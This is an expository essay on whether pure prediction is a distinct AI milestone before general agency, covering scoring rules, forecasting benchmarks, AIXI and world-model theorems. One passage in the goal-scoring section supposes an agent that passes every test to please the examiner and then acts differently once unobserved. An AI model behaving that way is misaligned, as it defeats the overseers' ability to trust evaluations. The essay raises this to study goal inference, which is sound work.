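# Whether narrow prediction is a distinct milestone before general agency in AI

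## Prediction, evaluation and action: what the question asks

In artificial intelligence, prediction means assigning probabilities to things not yet observed, and agency means pursuing a goal by acting on the world. Most accounts of rational choice combine the two. To choose well, one has to estimate what each available action would lead to, judge how good those results would be, and then act. Since prediction is only part of that job, it seems natural to expect machines to master it no later than the whole, and perhaps much earlier. Whether that expectation is right depends a lot on what "prediction" means.

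### The parts of a decision

A *predictor* is a system, or part of one, that assigns probabilities to observations or events. An *evaluator* assigns values to outcomes. *Action selection* is the part that uses these probabilities and values to choose an action and carry it out. An *agent* combines all three to pursue a goal.

*General agency* is a much stronger condition. It requires the ability to pursue many kinds of goals, over many steps, in unfamiliar settings. The chess program Stockfish is an agent, but only in chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use it as their example of narrow "steering" in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use two categories, prediction and steering, instead of the three above, because "steering" covers both having a goal and reaching it.

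The usual rule for joining the parts comes from expected utility theory, where "utility" is a number for how good an outcome is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, the expected utility of an action is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and the weights are the probabilities that the action leads to each. The rule is to choose the action with the highest average:

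$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{o} P(o \mid a) \times U(o)$$

Here *a* ranges over the available actions and *o* over the outcomes. The predictor supplies P(o | a), the evaluator supplies U(o), and action selection means finding the action with the largest sum and doing it. Philosophers disagree about exactly how to read "the probability of *o* given *a*", but for practical decisions the useful reading is the probability of *o* if someone takes action *a*. The theory is about how one ought to choose, and it doesn't require a brain or a program to have a separate part for each symbol.

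Suppose a river town can open a flood gate, which protects the houses but ruins some pasture. The chance of a flood is 0.1 if the town opens the gate and 0.3 if it keeps the gate closed. A flood causes a loss of 100 units, and opening the gate causes a loss of 15. Losses are negative utilities, so the town wants the lowest expected loss.

| Cost of opening | Expected cost if open | Expected cost if closed | Better choice |
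|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.1 × 100 + 15 = 25 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | Open |
| 25 | 0.1 × 100 + 25 = 35 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | Keep closed |

The forecast is the same in both rows, and only the price of pasture differs. Opening the gate lowers the chance of a flood by 0.2, which is worth 20, so the town should open it whenever opening costs less than 20. Only the difference between the two probabilities matters here, so a hydrologist who wrongly put them at 0.5 and 0.7 would be a far worse forecaster but would still give the town the right advice. A decision can therefore be good even when the prediction behind it is poor, and the reverse can also happen.

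The evaluator also has to specify how much better one outcome is than another, because a ranking alone may not be enough to determine the best action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If walking dry and unencumbered has a utility of 10, carrying the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

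Economists have used the same distinction to analyse what AI is good for. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) starts from a standard choice problem but drops the assumption that the decision maker already knows the payoffs. It uses "judgment" to mean the effort of working them out. For example, a bank would approve a card transaction it knew was honest and refuse one it knew was fraudulent. If it is unsure, it also has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Similarly, a scan report might give a mass in the liver a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign and a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant. Whether to do a biopsy also depends on how harmful an unnecessary biopsy or a missed cancer would be.

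Agrawal and colleagues' assumption that only humans can supply judgment now looks too strong, at least as a claim about capability. One can ask a language model to estimate what payoffs a bank would assign, and the answer is another prediction. Someone must still decide whose payoffs to use. I think *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) makes a better distinction by separating evaluation against a criterion from the judgement that the criterion is the right one, and both of these from the authority to commit. Software could calculate the loss of pasture exactly, but somebody would still have to decide whether a farmer's loss counts for as much as a householder's.

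### Agency already divided

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt divides agency into four parts: goals, implementation capacity, situational awareness and planning capacity. For example, a person may have the goal of getting a cup of tea. Their hands and legs provide implementation capacity, knowing where the kettle is provides situational awareness, and planning capacity lets them work out that they should go downstairs and put the kettle on. These parts may be intertwined in a person. Cotton-Barratt claims only that there could be agents whose parts are in different places, with some kind of scaffolding to pass information between them.

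People already have many such arrangements. A coach's client gets help with planning but keeps their own goals. Management consultants often supply their own understanding of the situation as well as the plan. An employee who builds a website to a brief deals with the obstacles but may not know why the company wanted it. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the wishes that the treatment should serve. A listed company is an odder case. The legal entity has a goal, maximising shareholder value, its board does the thinking, and the company then takes formal actions such as appointing a chief executive.

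Goals correspond roughly to the evaluator in the three-part division, and implementation capacity is the "carry it out" half of action selection. Prediction has no single counterpart, because it covers most of situational awareness and a good part of planning. Knowing that the river is high and the gate works is situational awareness. Knowing that opening the gate would cut the risk from 0.3 to 0.1 is also knowledge of the world, but a planner uses this kind of knowledge at every step and could hardly plan without it.

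The four-part division also covers the work of thinking of possible actions, which it includes in planning capacity. The expected-utility rule leaves this work out because it starts from a list of actions. In the river town, that list has two entries and is trivial to write down, but in most real problems, thinking of the options is a large part of the difficulty.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) treats goal-directed control and access to an environment as software capabilities that need not appear together. One system may break a goal into steps, revise its plan and decide when to stop without access to anything outside itself. Another may read and change files under very simple control.

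### Three things called prediction

Three different tasks go by the name of prediction in AI.

Language models first train on *next-token prediction*, the task of assigning probabilities to the next piece of a text. Given a newspaper report that breaks off at "the council voted to", a model assigns probabilities to possible continuations. It predicts the text of the report, and only indirectly the events the report describes.

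*Event forecasting* means assigning probabilities to real events whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as a flood in the town before the end of April.

A *world model* is an internal model of how an environment changes, including how it responds to actions, and so it supplies P(o | a). Suppose the town tosses a coin on each dangerous day to decide whether to open its gate, and opens it on half of them. Floods then follow on 20 per cent of dangerous days, and a forecaster who says "0.2" every time is exactly right on average. But the forecast doesn't help the town decide whether to open the gate, because that requires the probability of a flood under each action, 0.1 and 0.3.

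The term "world model" is used inconsistently. *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition and notes that people apply the label to video generators with no explicit notion of action. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Generating plausible future images is not enough to qualify. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets a similar requirement more formally. The agent sees only part of the environment's state, so the model has to infer the hidden part and then predict how an intervention would change the state. The stricter usage is the relevant one for the question of agency, because a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be an unreliable guide to control.

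The three tasks do not necessarily need different machinery. The systems in *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) put image patches and actions into a single sequence and generate the next video frame patch by patch, so they are world models that work by next-token prediction. A language model can also answer a question about next month's election in ordinary text. The tasks differ in what the system assigns a probability to, and a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on another.

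"Narrow" and "general" mean something different for each.

| Task | Narrow version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | One kind of text, such as weather bulletins | Text of any kind, on any subject |
| Event forecasting | One kind of event, such as tomorrow's share prices | Any question whose answer people can later check |
| World model | One environment, such as a board game or a single robot arm | The results of actions in settings the model has not met before |

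"Narrow" has a second sense, which causes a fair amount of confusion. A system that forecasts wars, harvests and court rulings is general in its subject matter, but if it only outputs probabilities, it is narrow in its function. "Narrow prediction", as a possible stage before general agency, is narrow in this functional sense. The interesting candidate is a system with very wide knowledge that only predicts. A program that forecasts only share prices can plainly exist without general agency, and nobody would learn much from its arrival.

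### What would make prediction a milestone

A milestone is a stated capability level whose arrival people can date and use to forecast or judge AI progress. "An AI system beats a panel of the best human forecasters on several hundred new questions from many fields" comes much closer to being one than "AI is good at forecasting", which is too vague. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* suggests that a forecasting target should track something people care about and be easy to forecast, and perhaps that it should depend only on what the AI can do. The last condition rules out targets such as a jump in economic growth, which also depends on factors such as regulation and investment.

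The question of whether prediction is a distinct milestone combines three questions: can engineers build it separately, can anyone measure it separately, and does it come first? A "yes" to one does not imply a "yes" to the others. For example, an optician can measure a child's eyesight on its own, even though the eyes develop along with the rest of the body. A component that engineers could build separately might also arrive late because nobody had much reason to build it earlier.

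*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit proposal for building prediction and agency separately. It proposes training a predictor that only estimates probabilities and putting whatever agency the system needs into a scaffold, meaning ordinary program code around the model that gives it tools, steps and sub-tasks. The paper is precise about where the boundary between the two should run, but the system is still only a design. Its first stage, which would mark every training text as either a claim somebody made or a direct observation, exists only as a list of requirements.

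Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, agree that high capability without agency is possible in theory, but expect economic pressure to favour autonomous systems. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), however, treats agency as a core part of how AI systems can become more intelligent. If that is right, it might be possible to build a predictor without agency, but its intelligence would be limited.

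Separate measurement looks easier, since one can grade a probability against what happened without knowing what anybody wanted.

The order matters because people who forecast AI progress often predict a sequence of milestones, dating each from the one before. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, goes from a superhuman coder to an AI researcher to superintelligence, with only months between steps. If one milestone is in the wrong place, every later date becomes unreliable. Strong event forecasting would be a warning that capable agents are close if it reliably came before general agency, but people who wait for that warning will get it too late if agents come first.

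The question also has practical importance for people who plan for AI's risks, because good AI forecasters would be most valuable before highly capable agents are in use, while there is still time to change plans in response to a forecast. *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting* argues that systems built on language models could greatly improve forecasting and decision-making, reduce foreseeable mistakes and make coordination easier. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists using AI to improve society's shared knowledge among the challenges that require advance preparation, alongside destructive new technologies and the risk that whoever controls superintelligence seizes power.

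## How predictions are scored, and why goals cannot be scored the same way

Prediction seems measurable separately, because a grader needs only the reported probability and a record of what happened. Turning these into a grade is hard, because some obvious methods reward forecasters for exaggerating.

### Rules that reward honesty

Let *p* be the reported probability of an event, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between them, so lower is better:

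$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is zero or negative, and higher is better:

$$\text{Log score} = y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Both are also strictly proper, which means that no other report does as well (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

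Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8. A forecaster who reports 0.8 gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecaster who reports 1.0 scores 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, which gives 0.20. More generally, if the true chance is *q*, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is the unavoidable penalty from uncertainty, and the second is the penalty for reporting the wrong number, which is zero only when *p* = *q*. Forecasters can't observe *q* directly, but they can do the same calculation with their best estimate of it, which shows that they have no reason to report anything other than that estimate.

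A naive rule scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If an event is 80% likely, reporting 1.0 scores 0.80 on average, while reporting 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same example in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but give 0.64, leaving out the second term. The error doesn't affect their point.

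| Reported chance of rain (true chance 0.8) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Naive rule (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | **0.16** | **−0.50** | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | minus infinity | **0.80** |

Counting the share of correct yes-or-no guesses has a similar flaw. Someone who gives rain a 0.51 chance and someone who gives it a 0.99 chance both guess "rain" and get the same mark.

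### One question or several

Under the logarithmic rule, a series of forecasts gets the same total score whether the grader adds the scores for each forecast or scores the whole sequence as a single forecast. The Brier score lacks this property. Yudkowsky illustrates it in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* with a light that flashes red, green or blue. A forecaster gives green a 60 per cent chance on the first flash and, if green comes up, gives blue a 25 per cent chance on the second. This gives the sequence "green, then blue" a 15 per cent chance. If that sequence occurs, the two methods give the same score because log 0.60 + log 0.25 = log 0.15. The second forecast has to be conditional on the first result for the probabilities to multiply in this way.

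The Brier score depends on how the questions are divided. If a forecaster gives each of two coins a 0.5 chance of heads and both land heads, the two scores add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If the forecaster instead makes a single forecast, giving "both heads" a 0.25 chance, the score is 0.5625.

Developers train language models with the logarithmic rule, which gives a model the same total score on a newspaper report whether one treats the report as a thousand small predictions or one large one. Training a model to predict the next piece of text therefore also trains it to predict whole texts.

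McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* defends the logarithmic rule on other grounds. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only proper rule (apart from a change of scale) that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a 0.7 chance, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of showing a six and Beatrice thinks it has an even chance. The coin lands heads, so the experimenter doesn't roll the die. Summed over the three outcomes, Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Lower is better, so Amy does worse because of her forecast for the die. The logarithmic rule gives them equal scores because they gave heads the same probability.

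The usual objection to the logarithmic rule is that it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. McCutcheon accepts the penalty as fair and points out that forecasters can easily avoid it. Even assigning the true outcome a probability of one in a trillion brings a penalty of only about 40 bits, where one bit is the penalty for assigning it a probability of one half.

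The best rule for scoring predictions can depend on what people will use the forecasts for, so Yudkowsky and Soares go too far in concluding that there is, roughly, only one really good way to evaluate predictions. Gneiting and Raftery explain that using a proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events amounts to weighting many simple decisions, each with its own probability threshold for acting. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives extra weight to those near 0 and 1.

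All strictly proper scoring rules agree on the ideal forecast, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. Suppose a flood has a true chance of 5 per cent, and one forecaster reports 0.1 per cent while another reports 15 per cent. The first has the better expected Brier score (0.050 against 0.058, where lower is better), but the second has the better expected log score (−0.25 against −0.35, where higher is better). If the river bank is worth inspecting whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 2 per cent, a town relying on the first forecast will skip an inspection it should have made. The second forecast would lead the town to move its cattle unnecessarily if moving them is worthwhile only above 10 per cent. Choosing between the two forecasts therefore requires a judgement about which mistakes matter.

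### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares use how forecasts are scored to distinguish prediction from steering, their term for having a goal and reaching it. Two minds that start with the same information should make more similar predictions as they improve, because both are trying to match the same world. A system that learns to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky will come to expect blue, grey or black, whatever technology its designers used. But two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war have similar skills and try to bring about opposite results.

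Yudkowsky and Soares draw a conclusion about engineering from this. If a predictor keeps making some mistake, more data and computing power may well remove it, because the training already rewards the right answer. More power will also make an agent better at steering, but it won't automatically change the destination to one that people would approve of. (They argue separately that very good prediction itself requires planning, which is a question about building a predictor rather than grading one.)

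Predictions converge only when forecasters have the same information and enough outcomes to expose their differences. Two hydrologists may agree about every ordinary spring and still give very different odds for a flood that comes once in five hundred years, and neither will live to see enough such floods to settle the disagreement. They still disagree about a matter of fact, whereas a farmer and a householder who agree on every probability can want the flood gate in different positions because they have different goals.

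### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem adds

Yudkowsky and Soares also support their distinction with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four conditions on a person's preferences:

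- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity:** someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.

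The theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, this indifference means Bangkok must have 3/4. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but the relative distances are fixed. The choice of destination is free in the formal sense that the conditions do not restrict which city the traveller should like best. Someone with the reverse preferences could satisfy them equally well.

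The theorem's lotteries come with their probabilities already stated, however, so it doesn't derive beliefs from behaviour. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a result that does. He started from preferences over acts whose results depend on uncertain facts, and showed that preferences meeting certain conditions determine both a unique set of probabilities and a utility scale. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if there is a flood than win the same prize if a coin lands heads must think the flood is more likely than heads.

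Savage's method needs a very wide range of choices, including some that nobody could make. Ordinary behaviour reveals much less. Suppose the river town opens its gate when doing so costs 15 and keeps it closed when doing so costs 25. The town might believe that opening the gate cuts the risk of a flood by 0.2 and that a flood costs 100, or that opening it cuts the risk by 0.1 and a flood costs 200. Opening the gate is worth 20 in both cases, so an observer who sees only what the town does with the gate can't separate its forecast from its values.

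Neither theorem shows that a decision maker has separate parts for predicting and evaluating. Zynda (2000), in *Representation theorems and realism about degrees of belief*, argues that a decision maker who can be represented as having probabilities doesn't necessarily have them, since the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that the derived numbers need not match anyone's actual beliefs and desires, but suggest that real beliefs and desires are still the best explanation of preferences that fit the pattern so well. That argument may be reasonable for people, but it is weaker for a trained program, which could have learned good choices directly. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves deny that real AI systems have cleanly separated modules for predicting and evaluating.

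Many people's choices don't fit the pattern. Offered either $2,400 for certain or a draw in which 33 tickets out of 100 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing, they take the certain money. If the same 66 tickets pay nothing under both options, they choose the chance of $2,500. This pair of choices, which the economist Maurice Allais made famous, violates independence, because the 66 tickets pay the same under both options each time. No assignment of utilities can account for both choices. Yudkowsky and Soares would call such a chooser inefficient, but many people see nothing irrational in these choices.

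### What an average score can hide

A forecaster's score is usually an average over many questions, so it depends heavily on which questions are chosen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions that are toss-ups and 50 about events with a 5 per cent chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the toss-ups, and averages 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but cuts the average on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10 overall. The second forecaster has the better score because lower is better, although the first would be more useful to anyone worried about disasters.

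Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable, though a benchmark can adjust for difficulty. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, does this. Scores also depend on the mix of subjects. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,353 were about security and defence, and nearly all of those came from one database of armed conflicts.

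Another common measure is calibration, which is how closely forecast probabilities match how often events happen. Events given a 10 per cent chance, for example, should happen about 10 per cent of the time. A less useful forecaster can score better on this measure. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 per cent chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the candidates. Another gives 10 per cent to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5 per cent to each of the rest. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated but has a better average Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first (lower is better).

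A proper rule also encourages honesty only in forecasters who want the best expected score, and people who enter a contest often want to come first instead. Suppose many questions depend on one election in which both results are equally likely. An honest forecaster says 0.5 throughout and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one result as certain scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which is twice as bad on average but much more likely to win the contest. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to structuring answers "to maximize my probability of winning". Testing forecasters over several separate periods makes such luck harder to repeat.

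Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, provide good evidence both for separate grading and for its limits. They trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about real events, grading only its final probability against the outcome, not its reasoning. The system that looked up each outcome had no access to the forecast. The researchers repeated the training with five proper scoring rules and tested each version on 965 new questions.

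| Training rule | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Ranking of likely over unlikely events (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Rule weighted towards probabilities near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five versions improved on the original, so grading by outcomes alone can train a forecaster. The Brier and logarithmic versions had almost the same Brier score, but one was better at telling likely events from unlikely ones and the other at assigning them accurate probabilities. Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each version's improvement came from less systematic bias, more use of relevant information and less random noise. The mix differed even between versions with similar average scores. The main comparison used only one training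 run per rule, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the results still suggest that a single average is not a complete measure of predictive ability.

### Scoring an agent's skill

Skill at reaching a given goal can also be measured. One can grade Stockfish by the games it wins, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that an instructor can teach a student to drive without knowing where the student will want to go.

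*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities for a goal it has been given. The tests use subtasks to estimate what a model can do, then measure how fully it uses those abilities in a larger task. For instance, a model may be able to take repeated measurements but stop before it has enough for an accurate estimate. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

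It is harder to work out an agent's goal than to score a prediction. A common method compares the agent's actions with the best possible actions for a candidate goal, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may only show a lack of ability. An agent that never reaches the exit of a maze may be lost, or it may not be looking for the exit. The study therefore also examines the agent's internal activations for traces of the goal's location and of planned moves.

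An agent's success in tests also leaves its goal uncertain. An agent that opens the flood gate correctly in every test might be trying to protect the houses or to please the examiner, and those aims could lead to different actions once the examiner leaves. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no simple, ungameable metric for how much an AI is trying to reach the outcome people want. Even if we knew the agent's aim fully, no record of floods could show whether saving houses is a better goal than saving pasture.

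Prediction and agency can thus both be scored against what happens in the world, once somebody has chosen the forecaster's questions and the agent's goals. The choice of goal itself has no score. When dating milestones, winning nine games in ten against the world chess champion is as definite a target as any Brier score, so ease of grading alone gives no reason to treat prediction as the earlier or more distinct achievement.

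## Whether every capable agent already contains a forecaster

If prediction is part of an agent's job, then anyone who builds a capable agent may have built a forecaster along the way. The near-subset claim turns this thought into an argument about timing:

1. A general agent has to predict the results of its actions.
2. People can draw those predictions out and use them to answer forecasting questions.
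3. A good forecaster needs little that a general agent lacks.

If every capable agent already contains a forecaster, strong forecasting should arrive no later than general agency. A theorem now supports the premise that agents have to predict, but its conditions weaken the rest of the argument.

### An agent with a predictor inside it

The clearest case of an agent that contains a forecaster is AIXI, an idealised agent described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003). It builds on Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which uses every computer program whose output matches the data so far and weights each by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the forecast depends mostly on short programs, which amount to simple explanations. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, the forecasts converge rapidly on the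 true probabilities.

This works for a forecaster who only watches. Hutter's earlier *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* treats sequence prediction and classification as problems of this passive kind, but not game playing, where the system's own moves affect what it sees next. In AIXI, each program therefore takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. As *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains, this extends Solomonoff's weights to include actions. The agent's choice at step *k*, when it will act until step *m*, is

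$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards. The last sum is the predictor, and it covers every program *q* that would turn those actions into those observations and rewards. The bracketed sum of rewards is the evaluator, and the alternating maximisations and sums are the search for the best action.

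Suppose only two programs fit the agent's history, one 3 bits long and the other 5 (real programs would be far longer). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to 1. Under the shorter program, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns nothing. Under the longer one, going left earns nothing and going right earns 3. With one step to go, left has an expected reward of 0.8 and right has 0.6, so AIXI goes left. Someone who wanted only a forecast could use the 0.8 probability that going left will earn a reward and ignore the rest.

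The near-subset claim is thus true of AIXI by construction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests that optimal intelligence may be just optimal prediction combined with optimal decision making. But no computer can run AIXI. Hutter's computable variant considers only programs up to length *l* and running time *t*, and takes time on the order of *t* × 2^*l*. A length limit of 100 bits would multiply *t* by about 10^30.

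AIXI also shows only that one can build an ideal agent around a predictor. A trained program might have learned good responses without learning to predict anything. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argued that the world is its own best model and that a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to it.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. This holds whatever the agent's design or training.

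The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with a fixed transition probability P. The agent always sees the current state exactly, has at least two actions available, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of items on its longest list. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent.

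An observer can then estimate P from what the agent chooses to do:

1. The observer offers the agent a choice of two goals. Both involve trying action *a* in state *s* a total of N times. The agent succeeds at one goal if *s′* follows at most *k* times, and at the other if *s′* follows more than *k* times.
2. Each goal requires a different opening move, so the agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen.
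3. The observer repeats the offer with larger and larger values of *k*. At some point the agent switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*".
4. For a perfect agent, the switch comes at the median number of successes, which is close to N × P. Dividing by N gives an estimate of P.

Each try adds two items to the list (getting to *s* and taking the action, then landing in the right kind of state), and the opening move adds one, so *n* = 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate is at most

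$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P = 0.5, 50 tries (so *n* = 101) and δ = 0.1, the limit is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the observer's estimate must lie between about 0.425 and 0.575.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and in this example the estimate is exactly right. The chance of more than 24 successes in 50 is 0.556, and the chance of at most 24 is 0.444. An agent that chose the worse goal would have only 80 per cent of the best possible chance, but δ = 0.1 requires at least 90 per cent. The agent therefore has to switch at exactly 25, which gives an estimate of 25/50 = 0.5.

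| True probability P | Goal depth *n* | Allowed shortfall δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.224 |
| 0.5 | 901 | 0.9 | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

Even an agent that does far worse than the best possible one must have learned an accurate model if it stays within its bound on long enough goals. But the model can be much less accurate for rare events. When P is 0.01, the possible error is larger than P itself, and when P is 0.002, it is more than three times as large. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent need not learn about unlikely transitions. This is a serious gap for extracting a forecaster from the agent, because people often want forecasts of rare disasters.

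The result holds only for agents with long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate outcome of its next action can be optimal without revealing anything about the size of the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best for each target. If it wants to avoid a flood today, it should open the flood gate whether doing so lowers the chance of a flood from 0.3 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 0.01.

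To test their method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simpler version of the method to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

| Training steps | Mean error, goals of depth 10 | Mean error, goals of depth 100 | Mean error, goals of depth 600 |
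|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Longer goals hardly helped with the agents trained on 500 steps, presumably because those agents had learned too little for longer goals to reveal much more. However, all the agents had explicitly learned a model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour alone, but not that agents built without a model develop one.

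The conference version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" fits the theorem better than "need". Richens and colleagues point out that they proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

### How much the goals assume

The choice between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*" successes is very close to a forecasting question. This is especially clear in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), which extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the true state. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. After its opening move, the agent can act at random and still do as well as possible. It only has to judge correctly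 which outcome is more likely.

Cifuentes also found simpler goals that reveal the same information. Suppose an agent would rather aim for three dangerous days in a row without a flood than for a single flood, but would choose a single flood over four such days in a row. If the agent is optimal, the chance of a flood on a dangerous day must be between about 0.276 and 0.318. An agent that can make such choices correctly already knows the odds quite well, even if we don't call it a forecaster.

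*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calls the original class of goals unnatural for a similar reason. It instead considers an agent that maximises a single reward. If every environment is equally likely beforehand, learning the agent's best policy gives an observer exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about its environment, where *n* here is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of such an environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent may know more than its actions reveal, but it doesn't need to in order to be perfect at one task. The strength of the original theorem therefore comes mostly from the variety of goals.

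In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) relaxed the conditions differently, requiring the agent to do well only on average. Nayebi also proved that an agent with incomplete information needs a memory. If two histories look the same at the latest step but call for opposite bets, an agent without memory will treat them alike and do badly on at least one.

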